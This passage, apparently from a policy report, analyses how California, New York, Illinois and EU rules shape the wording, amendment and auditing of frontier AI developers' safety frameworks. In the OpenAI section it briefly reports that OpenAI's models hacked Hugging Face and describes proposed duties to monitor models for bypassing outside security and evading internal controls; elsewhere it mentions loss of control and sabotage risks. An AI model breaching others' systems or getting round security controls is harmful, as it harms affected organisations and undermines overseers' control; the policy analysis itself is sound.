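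The Office also faces political pressure from several sides. In a letter to EU leaders, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market where necessary. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to Uuk's newsletter from the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind and Anthropic want a larger role for practices that the industry develops alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). If such practices became a formal European standard, providers could rely on it instead of the code, and much of the wording that each company now chooses might become uniform.

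By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, required measure or binding commitment under these powers, so claims about how its supervision affects the wording of frameworks are still predictions and may remain so for some time. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. If an AI Act case began early in 2027 and took as long, it would end in 2029, after signatories had reviewed their frameworks at least twice more.

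## Amendment rights and outside audits

Large developers in the American states must review their frameworks at least once a year and may rewrite them whenever they like. This freedom reduces their need for qualifiers such as "where practicable", because they can change a promise when a difficulty appears. If they could never withdraw a promise, they would have to allow for every future difficulty when drafting it, and such a qualifier would be the easiest way to do that.

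### The rules on changing a framework

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same rule in almost identical words, and Illinois has copied it.

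No official has to approve the change, and the company doesn't have to announce it in advance. California's law also leaves "material modification" undefined, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. Replacing a 24-hour deadline with a 72-hour one is surely material. Changing "will suspend" to "will seek to suspend" removes most of the commitment, but the edit looks small enough that a company might treat it as immaterial.

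Developers also write part of the amendment rule themselves, because the sixth of the ten topics is how a developer updates its framework. A framework could provide that only the board may weaken a commitment, and only after 60 days' public notice. A company with that clause would break its own framework if it dropped a commitment overnight. But neither state requires such a clause, and a cautious lawyer would probably write "we may update this framework from time to time".

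### A testing promise that the company cannot keep

Suppose a company promises in its framework that an independent laboratory will test each new model within six weeks of the end of training. At the end of week 3, the laboratory tells the company it cannot start until week 8. That day, the company decides to change "six weeks" to "ten weeks".

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends |
| 21 | The laboratory reports the delay, and the company changes its promise |
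| 42 | The original deadline passes |
| 51 | Last day to publish the change and the justification |
| 70 | The new deadline |

The original deadline passes nine days before the company must disclose that it changed the promise. Neither statute specifies when a change takes effect. The company would argue that the change took effect on day 21. An attorney general could reply that the law requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the old promise still applied on day 42. A careful company would publish the change at once, especially if it planned to release the model before the disclosure deadline. Otherwise readers would compare its transparency report with the six-week promise still on the website.

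The company could also have missed the deadline without changing anything, or have promised only "reasonable efforts to arrange timely outside testing" from the start. The probabilities from the earlier drafting example allow a rough comparison. A company that misses a specific deadline has a 25% chance of being sued and, if sued, an 80% chance of losing. Under the "reasonable efforts" wording, only a quarter of such delays would break the promise, and the state would win only 20% of the cases.

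| Choice | Chance of liability | Expected sanction, $1 million loss | Expected sanction, $30 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend in time | Near zero, if the change is valid | Near zero | Near zero |
| Miss the deadline | 20% | $200,000 | $6 million |
| Guarded promise from the start | 1.25% | $12,500 | $375,000 |

The table leaves out the embarrassment of amending, since the company must explain in public why it is testing its model later than it promised. If avoiding that embarrassment is worth more than $200,000 to a company facing California's maximum penalty, it might prefer to say nothing and hope nobody notices. If the company stood to lose $30 million, it would amend unless avoiding the embarrassment was worth more than $6 million. A low penalty therefore also makes honest amendment less attractive.

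The right to amend also affects how the company words its promise in the first place. If the company foresees half of its departures early enough to amend, the expected sanction for the specific promise falls from 4% of the loss to 2%. If the expected sanction for the guarded promise stays the same, the break-even chance of losing a case over vagueness falls from 3.75% to 1.75%, so specific wording is easier to justify.

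But a company can amend its framework only for problems it foresees. It had three weeks' warning of the laboratory's delay, but it would have no warning of an emergency in which nobody can reach the engineer who controls access to a dangerous model at night. The right to amend should therefore encourage exact promises about scheduled work, such as tests and reports, more than about emergencies.

### Whether easy amendment makes promises cheap

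The obvious objection is that a promise means little if the company can withdraw it three weeks before it falls due. A developer could publish demanding commitments, win praise for them and delete each one as its deadline approached. If it foresaw every difficulty, its expected sanction would be zero, and the duty to adhere to its framework would no longer affect its conduct.

Defenders of the rule can answer that publishing a justification exposes a company to criticism. Employees, customers and journalists can compare the old text with the new one, and some will feel cheated, as some of Anthropic's supporters did when it withdrew its promise to pause. The company also can't safely invent a respectable reason. If it postponed a test to beat a competitor to market and blamed the laboratory, it would probably violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

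That answer is only partly convincing, because the statutes set no standard for the justification. "We have revised our testing schedule to reflect operational experience" might be enough. A company could also hold changes that weaken its framework until the annual review, then include them among twenty harmless edits so they are harder to notice. The deterrent depends on somebody reading the revisions closely, although a small nonprofit could do that for the five to eight companies involved.

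Advance notice would answer more of the objection. If a weaker commitment took effect only 30 days after publication, the company in the example could publish its change on day 21, but the six-week promise would remain in force until day 51. The company could lower its promises for the next model without escaping the one that was nearly due. It would sometimes have to keep a pointless commitment for another month, which seems a small drawback. California, New York and Illinois do not require this notice.

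### Changing the text after the conduct

Suppose the company misses the deadline on day 42 and rewrites the promise on day 50. Both penalty sections apply to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and neither statute makes amendments retroactive. The natural reading is that the text in force on day 42 applies, so the later change doesn't cure the breach. Otherwise any developer could escape a penalty by amending its framework before trial. The change might stop a continuing breach from growing, or help convince a judge that the violation was not severe. It could also hurt the company if, in justifying the change, the company admits that the test was late.

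However, the 30-day publication period makes it hard to prove when a company changed its framework. A company that publishes its new text on day 70 could claim that it made the change on day 41. An attorney general would need minutes or emails to show that the company actually made the change a week after missing the deadline. A framework can prevent this dispute by providing that no change takes effect before publication, which would burden an honest company very little.

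### What an Illinois auditor checks

An auditor with access to the minutes could settle the question of dates, and Illinois will require large developers to hire one. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies. The House passed the Senate's text 110 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments.

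Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. Illinois's own framework duty begins on the same date. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, so it must ask whether the company:

- published a framework that covers the ten topics;
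- followed it;
- reviewed it within the year, and published and justified any material change;
- issued the required transparency reports;
- avoided materially false or misleading statements.

The audit covers adherence, completeness and truthfulness, but not adequacy. For example, an auditor does not have to decide whether 24 hours is fast enough to suspend a dangerous model. The completeness standard uses California's wording, "describes how", without New York's "in detail".

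The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. In the earlier example of a model that went offline after 30 hours instead of 24, the auditor could find the delay in the logs without waiting for a whistleblower. The auditor might still leave it out of the report if they thought six hours immaterial.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company still chooses the auditor, pays it, and can hire a different one next year.

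Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if those officials request access to the report, the act gives them only a version with the permitted redactions. It also exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some by other means.

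A bad audit report has no automatic consequence. The auditor's recommendations don't bind the company, and the penalty section, which sets the same amounts as New York's, penalizes a developer for failing to have an audit, not for doing badly in one. The attorney general would have to sue over the underlying breach and prove it. But attorneys general in Illinois, California and New York could all use the report to decide where to look. If a company uses one framework in all three states, an Illinois auditor may supply the evidence for a California case.

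### How audits could change the wording

Audits make it more likely that someone will discover a broken promise, which gives lawyers a reason to hedge. The table adds an audit to the earlier example of a well-staffed attorney general.

| Effect of the audit | Suit over conduct | Challenge to vague wording | Specific wording is safer if she wins more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 25% | 25% | 15% |
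| Auditor reports broken promises | 60% | 25% | 36% |
| Auditor also reports promises it could not test | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Auditor reports mainly promises it could not test | 25% | 60% | 6.25% |

The figures are invented, but they show why the contents of the audit report matter. Illinois clearly requires an auditor to report broken commitments, at least material ones, but it doesn't expressly require a list of commitments too vague to test. The report's recommendations concern how the company can better ensure compliance, so an auditor could meet its duty without criticising vague wording such as "where practicable".

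Three provisions could still lead an auditor to raise the problem. The report must explain the audit's methodology, and a candid auditor would say there that it had nothing to measure. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The act doesn't name any, but the American accounting profession's standards for checking compliance call for objective, measurable criteria. An auditor that followed them might ask the company to define "reasonable steps" before certifying that the company had taken them. Finally, the auditor must assess whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its duties, which gives the company a reason to name a responsible officer in the framework.

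These pressures are indirect, and the act as written gives more reason to expect guarded wording than specific wording. The legislature could change that by adding one sentence that requires auditors to list every commitment they could not test.

Auditors' incentives could favor either vague or precise commitments. An auditor that wants next year's contract may find vague ones convenient, since it can easily conclude that the company substantially complied with them. One that worries about its reputation would rather certify something it can check. Both would be happy with a promise to send the board a memorandum within 30 days, which is easy to check and easy to keep. Audits might therefore make frameworks more precise but less demanding.

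Companies also have all of 2027 to remove promises they would not want an auditor to examine. California's amendment rule would make them publish and justify any material cuts, so outsiders could see whether this happens.

### California's two auditor laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The bills prepare for audits that a later law or a customer might require, but neither requires a developer to have its framework audited.

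In a press release published by the California State Senate, SB 813's author says the bill creates a "voluntary flexible framework". From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a commission to write minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards based on emerging best practice. The advanced standards could have become the basis for an adequacy review of AI systems, though not of frameworks. In a letter, the software trade group BSA welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and the standards, and made clear that no developer has to hire a verification organisation.

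AB 1405 regulates the auditors by creating a state registry and setting standards of independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A registered auditor must also give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the act, according to a bill digest on CalMatters. The State Assembly's analysis of the 2025 version of the bill defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires. If the final act kept that definition, it adds nothing to SB 53 for now, because SB 53 requires no audit. Any effect on frameworks will come later. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements. Opponents of such a requirement could no longer object that California has no way to identify a qualified auditor.

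### What OpenAI asked California to add

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after disclosing that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack had not triggered the law's disclosure rules. The request is evidence of which duties a regulated company will accept in a statute.

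Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the two main proposals. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger protections to stop models from getting around internal security controls. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's wider position in two posts, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026) and *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026).

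| Duty | OpenAI's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and risk assessments | Accepts it in state law |
| Report serious safety incidents | Accepts it in state law |
| Undergo independent audits | Accepts it in state law, but prefers federal rules for technical assessments |
| Monitor models during training and evaluation | Asked California to require it |
| Notify organisations whose security a model has breached | Advocated it in California |
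| Submit to highly technical reviews by a state | Opposes it, because federal experts are better placed |

OpenAI was asking for a duty it was already starting to perform. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by September the company had expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and that it described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that already faces such costs and delays benefits if its rivals must face them too. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposals could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. Smaller competitors would be less disadvantaged if the new duties applied only to developers with over $500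 million in revenue, as SB 53's framework duties do. The duties would then mostly affect OpenAI's large rivals.

A duty in a statute also avoids the drafting problem, because developers can't reduce their risk of violating it by writing a vaguer framework. If only OpenAI promises in its framework to monitor every training run, only OpenAI risks breaking that promise, whereas a California monitoring requirement would put every covered developer at the same risk. But lawmakers may put the qualifiers in the statute instead. The proposed monitoring duty covers only conduct that could both bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, and the notice duty applies only if a model "materially" accesses, alters or destroys something.

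Neither proposal would raise SB 53's penalties, let private parties sue or require more detailed frameworks, but OpenAI doesn't necessarily oppose such changes. It supported the RAISE Act, which requires more detail and has a higher penalty for repeat violations, and the Illinois act, which includes audits. Its position has also changed. In August 2025 Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* describes this as a change of emphasis instead, because the 2025 letter didn't name SB 53.

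OpenAI risked little by making the request, since it came in the last days of the legislative session, when lawmakers had little time to pass an amendment. None of the four California bills that the company endorsed on 9 September would have made these changes to SB 53. The request also came from only one company, a month after an embarrassing attack, and its competitors may want something different.

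OpenAI is most reluctant to let states judge whether its safeguards are good enough. In September Lehane wrote that developers should have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", which would require somebody to decide what counts as effective. He supported California's plan to designate qualified private assessors while Congress fails to act, but he preferred federal standards for that work. In July he had warned states against doing highly technical reviews themselves.

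## What developers have published

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published a safety framework before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and each has published a new or revised one since. The later documents contain plenty of escape clauses, but many of these were written before the law existed, so their presence alone doesn't show that the law made developers write more cautiously. More clearly, some companies have since begun to put their legal promises and their voluntary ones in different documents.

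### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4. The table compares version 3.4 with version 2.2, the last one before the law took effect.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: action | Will run a full capability assessment | Will publish Risk Reports on its models |
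| Testing: trigger | Fourfold growth in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | A regular schedule, with updates for individual models |
| Threshold response: action | Will install the required safeguards, or "act promptly" to reduce the risk until it can | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" |
| Threshold response: exceptions | May lower the safeguards if a competitor creates the same risk without them | "Specifics may change"; "we cannot make guarantees" |
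| Outside assessment: action | Will commission a check on whether it followed its own procedures | Will submit Risk Reports to at least one "disinterested external party" |
| Outside assessment: trigger | About once a year | Models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "We", under governance rules similar to the old ones |

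Anthropic's commitments on how to respond to a dangerous capability have loosened most. Version 2.2 tied each threshold to safeguards Anthropic had to have in place. In version 3.4, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, the industry column calls for security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. In its own column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already applies to less dangerous models.

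That promise is weaker, but it is not especially vague. For basic chemical and biological weapons, the policy sets a minimum of filters at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for the purpose. An outsider with access to test results could check whether a new filter was worse than the old one.

Anthropic has also made one threshold more exact. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean faster progress or more productive researchers. Version 3.1 specified faster progress, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. Under the latest version, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means growth of about 81-fold. But the threshold also depends on whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the speed-up, which Anthropic judges.

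The outside reviewer now examines Anthropic's analysis of the risk, a more ambitious task than checking whether the company followed its procedures, as reviewers did before. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic says in the introduction that it "aims" to obtain outside review but lists the review under "We will" in its plan for automated research, so opposing sides in a court case could each quote wording that supports their position.

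### Four other developers

OpenAI's last version before SB 53 was its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April of that year. At Google DeepMind, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3 of the Frontier Safety Framework a week before Newsom signed the law. AGORA keeps an archived copy of Meta's earlier text, the *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, and xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework in August.

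| Developer | Testing before release | Response at a threshold | Outside assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Where OpenAI thinks it warranted, available and feasible | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | Wide release only after approval of a written case that the model is safe | May use outside evaluators for an additional signal | An internal governance body |
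| Meta | Its most advanced models | Stop development at the highest risk level, withhold release at the next | Outside experts, where appropriate | A leadership team |
| xAI | Tests and limits that it "may utilize" | Release only if the model lies less than half the time on a standard test | May share details with outside testers | Staff it intends to make responsible for each risk |

Under most of these commitments, the company will not release the model until a condition is met. These commitments need no deadline, because a company that is slow to meet the condition delays its own product. The invented 24-hour rule concerns a model that is already public, where every extra hour could matter. None of the four sets a time limit in hours or days for that situation.

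A numerical limit can still leave open which models it covers. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week after xAI published a 50% limit on lying, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% on the test. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but according to the article, the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which was within the limit.

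OpenAI's dispute with The Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex also concerned which models a rule covered, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its own language ambiguous. In both cases, the company's leeway came from the scope of the rule rather than from a phrase such as "where practicable". Lawmakers who want enforceable frameworks should therefore examine scope as closely as qualifiers.

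Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the risks its old framework covered, which were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta calls the April 2026 version "more rigorous" and publishes it alongside a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. SB 53 counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so the law's rules on what frameworks must contain may explain the addition. But the EU's Code of Practice names the same risk, and Meta may simply have become more worried about it.

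Google DeepMind's version 3.1, also from April 2026, merged its sections on misalignment and automated research, added another set of capability levels, and raised its security standard against misuse to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers this an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

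### The separate legal documents

Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53. The company released the plan, its Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. An index by the testing nonprofit METR, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, lists a version dated March 2026, so Anthropic seems to have revised the framework within about three months. If the revision was material, California law required Anthropic to publish a justification.

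By Anthropic's own account, the compliance framework deals with:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- sabotage by AI systems and loss of control;
- tiers for evaluating what models can do, and the approach to mitigations;
- protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents.

The thresholds in version 3.4 of the voluntary policy concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. The content duty seems to have made the company address risks it might otherwise have left out of its formal policy.

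The more demanding promises appear in the voluntary policy. In it, Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security once its models can automate AI research, and to keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for signs of trouble. Under certain conditions, it also promises to match its recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. None of this appears in Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework. According to the summary, the framework "describes how" the company manages risk, a phrase also used in California's statute. The summary includes no promise to pause, and SB 53 doesn't require one.

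Anthropic says it also split the documents to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on its most important measures instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation. That is believable, since a policy that staff are supposed to remember shouldn't be a list of statutory requirements. But keeping the documents separate can also be convenient for lawyers.

OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026. It describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The older Preparedness Framework keeps the internal practices that go beyond those requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The new document also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI prepares under the European code. OpenAI therefore has at least three texts: a voluntary policy, a public legal document and a fuller European one that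 the AI Office receives.

In February, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI designated a different document as the one that counts under SB 53. If a court accepts that designation, a future complaint based only on the Preparedness Framework would be harder to bring, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have been responding to the accusation, but it also had an unrelated reason to act in the spring, because the Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers in August.

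xAI put its legal and voluntary promises together. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) states that the document complies with SB 53 and covers risks that include, but are "not limited to", the statutory kind. The June 2026 version from xAI (2026) also borrows terms from the European code. Because xAI's extra promises sit in the document it published for California, it would have trouble arguing that they are voluntary. The drafting model predicts that a company in this position will promise less than one with a second document to put its ambitions in.

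### Changes that came before the law

When a framework changes, the timing helps separate the possible causes. A company can't have rewritten its framework in 2024 to avoid a penalty that California enacted in late 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthens the interval between tests from three months to six |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind drops its fixed testing interval and says its measures may depend on what other developers do |
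| February 2025 | Meta limits security for its most dangerous models to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops a rule that it would test at every doubling of effective computing power |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before first applying it |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes limits that it "may utilize" |

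Three companies had promised to test at fixed intervals, and all three loosened or dropped the interval within about six months. They may have been anticipating regulation, since the EU was drafting its code throughout. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 only about two weeks before Anthropic's change, removing the most immediate threat of American regulation. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version is harder to classify because the California legislature had already passed SB 53, so the company could have read the bill before it became law.

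### Promises that proved hard to keep

Anthropic's account of the October 2024 revision is unusually frank. The company finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra days had allowed better tests, the missed deadline posed minimal risk, and the interval should be six months to avoid rushed work. It also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility".

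Nobody could have fined Anthropic for missing its deadline by three days. Embarrassment, or the inconvenience of the old rule, was enough to make it double the interval between tests. The new deadline was as precise as the old one but less demanding, which may have been sensible if the tests got better. A penalty might have led to the same revision sooner, but the episode shows that a developer may retreat from a specific commitment without legal pressure.

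The same may be true of an older Anthropic promise about ASL-4, the tier of safeguards after ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company might have abandoned it. Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change, though it linked to a marked-up copy that discussed it. Publishing marked-up copies is more open than replacing a file without comment, but few readers will open them.

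### Tests that can't settle the question

Developers also say they cannot write exact thresholds because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic once promised to test early enough to leave a safety margin before a sixfold increase in effective computing power, then admitted its methods couldn't give confident predictions about that margin. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automated research, but said ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

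Future of Life Institute (2025) found a related problem in Anthropic's previous policy. Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and it shared its list of worrying weapons capabilities only with selected organisations, such as a government safety institute. Publishing the list might help an attacker, but withholding it means the public can see only the general threshold and not the specific rule.

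Weak tests explain vague thresholds better than they explain weak responses. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could still promise to treat it as dangerous. Anthropic did something close to this when it committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. That commitment is easier to enforce than one that depends on a disputed test result.

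### Competitors and lawyers

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious developer loses its influence. The policy calls this a "collective action problem". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the change more critically, saying that Anthropic will no longer refuse to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one.

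Before 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already had a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved a similar right, provided it first confirmed that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledged the adjustment. Google DeepMind had published its own clause two months earlier. These three rivals all included clauses about other companies' behaviour before SB 53, which is strong evidence that competition affected the wording, but weaker evidence that competition forced them to include the clauses. Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise could justify doing so by saying that its competitors might not stop.

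No developer has said that it weakened a commitment in order to reduce its legal risk, though a company would be unlikely to announce this. The circumstantial evidence about version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy mostly suggests that legal risk was not the motive. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, so he began before SB 53 contained a duty to publish a framework. Anthropic had also put its legal commitments in a separate document 67 days before it released version 3.0. If Anthropic trusted this separation, weakening the voluntary policy would have added little legal protection.

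The company may not have fully trusted the separation between its voluntary policy and its mandated framework. SB 53's definition of a framework might cover the voluntary policy too, so a careful lawyer could have wanted the pause removed from that policy. Competition and legal advice could also both have been reasons for removing it, in which case nobody outside the company could say how much each contributed.

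Legal risk explains the separate documents better than testing or competition does, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed a second framework to run better tests or keep up with a competitor. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI describes its own in terms of legal requirements. The law's effect is therefore clearest in where companies put their promises, which corresponds to the "moving it elsewhere" method of guarding a commitment.

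### Scores from outside

Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed scoring of the 2025 frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people and grouped them into identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. They then scored the frameworks of twelve companies, the same number of policies that METR counted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect weaknesses that the companies share.

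Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unidentified risks. A drafter could fix the first problem by adding a number, but fixing the second requires the company to take on new work.

The scores measure more than precision, so a clear promise to do very little would not earn full marks. But they cover only the 2025 texts, written before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show a trend. Anyone rescoring the 2026 versions would have to decide which document to use. Anthropic's compliance framework might score well on coverage, while its voluntary policy might score higher on ambition. Combining the two would count voluntary commitments as legal ones.

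### How much five companies can prove

If the law had no effect and each of the five developers was equally likely to loosen or tighten a given commitment, the chance that at least four would loosen it would be 6 in 32, or about 19%. The chance that all five would loosen it would be about 3%. Checking three commitments for each company makes it more likely that a reader will find a pattern that arose by chance.

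The five companies also copy one another. The footnotes to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cite Anthropic's policy updates, its compliance framework for SB 53 and OpenAI's framework. If one company's lawyers choose a cautious phrase and two others borrow it, the shared wording reflects a single decision. The companies were also preparing for European enforcement and selling increasingly capable models, and no comparable group of large developers escaped all these influences.

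A close reading can still rule out some explanations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened or dropped their fixed testing intervals before SB 53, so the enacted law cannot have caused those changes. A close reading can also show when a company said less, wrote more precisely or moved a promise to another document. Establishing why a particular sentence changed would require the drafts and the lawyers' comments on them, which an attorney general with a subpoena is more likely to see than a researcher.
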